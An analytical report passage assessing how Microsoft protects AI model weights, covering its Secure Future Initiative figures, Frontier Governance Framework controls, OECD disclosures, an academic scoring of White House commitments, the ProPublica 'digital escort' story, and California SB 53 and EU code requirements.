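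Microsoft's email service also failed for most of a day in November 2026, and the company wrote its own post-mortem. A bank and two US government agencies had outages the same week. *Major Outages Mount as Trump-Emptied Cyber Board Sits Vacant* (Hanson, 2026) reported that officials had not tied any of the failures to hackers.

### Who checks Microsoft's figures

Microsoft produces the SFI figures itself, and outsiders can do little more than point out gaps in them. Microsoft reported a 73% success rate in fixing cloud vulnerabilities within a new, shorter time limit, but CIO Dive noted that the company had not said what the limit was. The rate was 72% in the next report, after Microsoft widened the programme to cover more vulnerabilities.

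Some informed outsiders have been favourable. Joyce (2024), in *Cyber Safety Review Board*, wrote of "significant effort by Microsoft" to clear out ageing technology and improve its basic security. Robert Joyce's praise carries some weight because he sat on the board that had just condemned the company's security culture, but it dates from April 2024, before SFI was expanded and nearly all the figures were published. Thurrott's *Microsoft Delivers an SFI Progress Report* rejected Microsoft's description of SFI as the largest cybersecurity engineering effort in history. Microsoft had halted development of its core software for a security campaign in 2002 but did not do so this time. The article still judged that the company seemed sincere about improving.

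The Cyber Safety Review Board, the outside body that had examined Microsoft most closely, has had no members since January 2025, when the Trump administration dismissed them all partway through an investigation into Chinese hacking. The memo ending their appointments, as quoted in SecurityWeek's *DHS Disbands Cyber Safety Review Board*, cited a commitment to "eliminating the misuse of resources". In a letter published that May by Senator Warner's office (2025), senators urged the Department of Homeland Security to re-establish the board. Greene (2025), in *What's Next for the Cyber Safety Review Board?*, called its structure vital to US cybersecurity but thought the administration could improve on the original design.

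The board still had no members when the outages occurred in November 2026. In *Quo iisti CSRB?*, Rosenzweig (2026) acknowledged that the explanations from Microsoft and the others might be accurate, but called them self-serving and wanted an independent body to investigate. Microsoft had earlier corrected its account of the stolen key only after the board pressed it repeatedly.

DiMolfetta (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*, reported on 18 November that members of both parties were backing a replacement board with AI in its remit. If it works like the old board, it will investigate incidents after they happen, so it could examine a theft of model weights but would not routinely check whether Microsoft was taking the precautions it had promised.

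## What Microsoft has shown about protecting weights

Microsoft has described how it protects model weights in an update for the UK's AI Safety Summit (Microsoft, 2023), two versions of its Frontier Governance Framework, and a 2025 report to the OECD. These are the company's own accounts, and they list controls but give no figures for how widely Microsoft applies them to weights or how well they work.

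### From the UK summit to the Frontier Governance Framework

Microsoft became more specific about weights between 2023 and 2025, then changed little in 2026 except which models it assesses.

| Statement | Controls on weights | What triggers stricter controls | Attackers named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, UK update, 2023 | Encryption "where applicable"; access control and monitoring in AI environments | "Risk", with no definition | External and internal threats in general |
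| Microsoft, framework, February 2025 | For high-risk models: encryption, access for certain teams only, several layers of defence, simulated thefts | A high or critical rating for a dangerous capability | For high-risk models, "most cybercrime groups and insider threats" |
| Microsoft, framework, February 2026 | Same as 2025 | Same ratings, but laws now largely decide which models Microsoft assesses | Same as 2025 |

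In the UK update, Microsoft reported that it was doing what it had promised in its July 2023 paper, using almost the same words. The footnotes to those sentences cite the July paper, which records the promises but not whether Microsoft later kept them. Microsoft added that it monitored its cloud infrastructure for insider threats.

Under the framework, Microsoft first screens its most advanced models with benchmarks of general skills, such as reasoning and software engineering. Every model it screens gets "robust baseline security protection", which Microsoft does not describe. If a model performs at the frontier, Microsoft examines it more closely and rates it low, medium, high or critical on its ability to act autonomously and to help people carry out cyberattacks or build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

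A high rating requires the controls in the table, including a rule that only core research, safety and security teams can access the weights of the most capable models. For a critical rating, Microsoft expects to add tamper-resistant workstations and physical limits on the bandwidth between the weights and the outside world. If the limit were one megabit per second, stealing one terabyte would take about three months.

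Microsoft bases the level of security on the rating a model gets before the company adds safety measures, such as training it to refuse harmful requests. This makes sense, because someone who steals the weights can retrain the model to stop refusing.

The framework is weakest against state hackers such as Storm-0558 and Midnight Blizzard, because its controls for high-risk models are meant to stop no more than most cybercrime groups and insiders. Microsoft's wording closely matches the third of the five security levels in RAND's study of model weights, and the top two levels are meant to stop leading states. In the 2026 version, Microsoft wrote that it uses RAND's levels as a benchmark for protecting unreleased weights, but did not say which level it aims for. It also did not say which attackers its controls for critical models should stop, and acknowledged that security practices for those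 models need more work.

Other organisations had not solved this problem either. The Institute for Security and Technology's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) describes a task force the institute set up in 2025 to work out how to protect weights from the most capable nation-states.

The main change in 2026 was to which models Microsoft screens. In the first version, it screened models that it was optimising for frontier capabilities or expected to have them, and models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. It now screens models that fall under frontier AI laws in the EU, California or New York. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk above 10^25 operations, a tenth of Microsoft's old figure, so the new rule probably covers more models. But Microsoft dropped the explicit trigger for models it expects to be unusually capable, which could matter if developers learn to build such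 models with less computing power.

Microsoft also added loss of control and harmful manipulation to the dangers it tracks. It has not yet set thresholds for either, so neither can give a model the high rating that brings stricter security.

The framework also seems to leave out most of the weights that mattered in 2023. Microsoft describes it as governing "first party frontier model development", and mentions other companies' models only where Microsoft has fine-tuned them using more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. An unmodified OpenAI model on Microsoft's servers therefore appears to fall outside it. In the UK update, Microsoft had asked readers to consult OpenAI's response alongside its own for a full account of OpenAI's models.

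### What Microsoft told the OECD

Microsoft's *G7 Hiroshama AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) is more informative about everyday practice, because the OECD's questionnaire included direct questions about access to unreleased weights and insider threats. Microsoft replied that it encrypts weights in storage and in transit, this time without the words "where applicable". It also said it separates development systems from production systems, gives staff the least access they need, and grants higher access only when they need it.

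Microsoft said that it has a Digital Security and Resilience Insider Threat Team, and that its red teams, which attack the company's own systems to find weaknesses, always assume the attacker already has inside access. This is good evidence that Microsoft has an insider threat programme. It doesn't show whether the team watches the people who can access weights, or whether it watches them as closely as people who handle other prized secrets, which is the comparison the pledge makes.

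Microsoft also told the OECD that it logs access requests and looks for anomalies, but that passage is about entry to datacentre buildings. It does not show that Microsoft records every time someone opens a file of weights, which is the kind of logging the Cyber Safety Review Board wanted cloud providers to keep for signing keys.

According to the OECD report, Microsoft's SFI commitments also apply to its AI technology. However, Microsoft's summaries of its November 2025 and July 2026 progress reports do not mention model weights. The July summary does mention an HSM for Azure that protects encryption keys for AI workloads. If Microsoft keeps the keys to its encrypted weights in such devices, a thief who copied the encrypted files would find them much harder to read.

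### A score of two out of three

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored 16 companies on what they had disclosed by the end of 2024. Two of the researchers independently scored every company. They agreed about three-quarters of the time, and the whole group settled the disagreements.

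Microsoft met 22 of the 30 indicators (73.3%), which put it fourth behind OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. It met two of the three indicators on weight security, as did OpenAI and Anthropic, and no company earned more from its disclosures. Those two cover having security controls around weights and limiting who can access them. Microsoft missed the third because the researchers found no insider threat detection "in relation to Phi or their AI services".

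Both of Microsoft's points rest on the UK update, so they reflect what the company said it did. The point for limited access looks generous even as a measure of disclosure. Under the researchers' criteria, a company had to restrict access to weights specifically, allowing only staff who needed them for their jobs. Their evidence for Microsoft was its general access control for AI technology and its logging of access requests, which in the UK update, too, covers access to datacentre buildings. They refused this point to Anthropic and Inflection because those companies had not tied their access controls to weights. By that standard, Microsoft would have scored one out of three.

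But denying Microsoft the point for insider threats seems harsh, because the company said in the UK update that it monitors its AI environments for internal as well as external threats. It is debatable whether that monitoring amounts to a detection programme.

The documents Microsoft published in 2025 might now earn it all three points, since the framework restricts access to some weights by team and the OECD report names an insider threat team. But Microsoft could have gained the extra point just by describing arrangements it already had, so a higher score would not necessarily mean the weights were safer.

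The choice of model is a bigger problem. Wang and colleagues judged each company on its flagship model, and for Microsoft they chose Phi-4, one of the small models whose weights it gives away. The UK update covers Microsoft's AI systems in general and predates Phi-4 by more than a year, so the score is not really about Phi-4. It is also little evidence of how Microsoft guards its copies of OpenAI's models.

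Wang and colleagues report the average score for weight security across the 16 companies as 17% in their abstract but 22.9% in their results. The difference comes from how they scored the data company Palantir. They gave it full marks by default in their tables because it did not develop frontier models, but listed it elsewhere among the companies that scored zero. The companies earned 11 of 48 possible points (22.9%) if Palantir gets full marks, and eight (about 17%) if it gets zero. Microsoft's score is the same either way.

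### How much Microsoft could safely disclose

A company might stay quiet about security out of caution. Wang and colleagues accept that fully disclosing how a company protects its weights could undermine that protection, and they note that the companies never promised to publish such details. But they argue that because each indicator was met by at least one company, the evidence suggests the others could disclose more without weakening their security.

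One company's disclosure doesn't prove that disclosure is harmless, because an attacker may have used it without anyone knowing. But the statements that earned points were very general, and a thief gains almost nothing from learning, for example, that Anthropic has an insider risk programme.

Microsoft's existing disclosures further weaken the case for secrecy. It already publishes figures on MFA coverage and on its progress in cutting applications' privileges, both defences that state hackers have beaten. It could publish similar information for weights, such as how many people can copy its most capable model and when an outside team last tried to steal it in a test. Network layouts and unfixed weaknesses should stay private, but an auditor could examine them in confidence and publish only a conclusion.

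The same problem affects the other White House commitments. A year after the companies made them, Grant Fergusson of the digital policy group EPIC complained in Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* that poor transparency made it hard to track compliance.

### Engineers in China and their American escorts

In July 2025 the news organisation ProPublica reported that Microsoft had for years used engineers in China to help maintain cloud systems for the US Defense Department. The engineers passed instructions to Americans with security clearances, known as digital escorts, who entered the commands for them. According to ProPublica, the escorts often lacked the technical skill to tell whether a command was harmful.

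Microsoft replied that its staff and contractors followed US government requirements and that the engineers had no direct access to customers' data or systems. Within days, it announced that teams in China would no longer support the department's cloud. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, later called the arrangement a breach of trust and demanded an outside audit.

Microsoft formally limited access to people with the right clearance, but those people typed commands they could not always judge on behalf of engineers without clearance. A company that restricts access by role therefore has to consider who can influence what happens on a system, as well as who holds an account. An employee who has access to weights and will run any script a more expert colleague sends gives that colleague some access too.

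ProPublica was not investigating AI and did not report that anyone had used the arrangement to steal data. It is not publicly known whether Microsoft has used escorts or engineers in China on systems that hold model weights. Microsoft's statement about the Defense Department's cloud doesn't answer this question, because the company also trains and runs models on its commercial cloud.

### What the new laws require

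California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the closest of the new laws to the pledge. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) quotes the law as requiring a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. The framework must cover how the developer secures unreleased weights against unauthorised modification or transfer by people inside or outside the company.

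SB 53 mainly makes companies' own promises enforceable. It sets no minimum level of security. A developer that breaks its framework, or makes false statements about following it, risks a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had already found measures on weight security in 11 of the 12 company policies it compared, including Microsoft's.

The law is weaker on disclosing thefts. Developers have to report critical safety incidents to the state, but a theft of weights counts as one only if it results in death or injury. A foreign intelligence service could copy a model and use it quietly, and the developer would not have to report the theft.

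SB 53 defines a large frontier developer as a company that has annual revenue above $500 million and has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. Microsoft easily meets the revenue requirement, so whether the law covers it depends on how much computing power it has used to train its largest models.

The EU's AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for general-purpose models with systemic risk and for the physical infrastructure behind them. Companies can demonstrate compliance by following a code of practice, which Microsoft signed in 2025. The code is much more detailed about weights than the pledge is. Signatories have to state which attackers they intend to stop, including insiders and non-state outsiders. They are also expected to keep a register of where they store unreleased weights, encrypt those weights, monitor access and vet the staff who can reach them,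 unless they achieve the same goals in another way.

The code's security rules exempt models less capable than one whose weights are already public, which could exclude some of Microsoft's smaller models. The code also requires signatories to define measurable levels of risk, as METR notes, whereas Microsoft calls the thresholds in its framework "qualitative". Those thresholds affect how weights are protected, because Microsoft uses them to decide which models get stricter security.

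The 2026 framework is Microsoft's main public response to these laws. Microsoft states in the change log that the EU code, SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, prompted the revision. All three put their main duties on the company that develops a model. For OpenAI's models, that is OpenAI, even when the weights are on Microsoft's servers. Microsoft's responsibility for those copies may therefore still rest largely on its contract with OpenAI and on the 2023 pledge.
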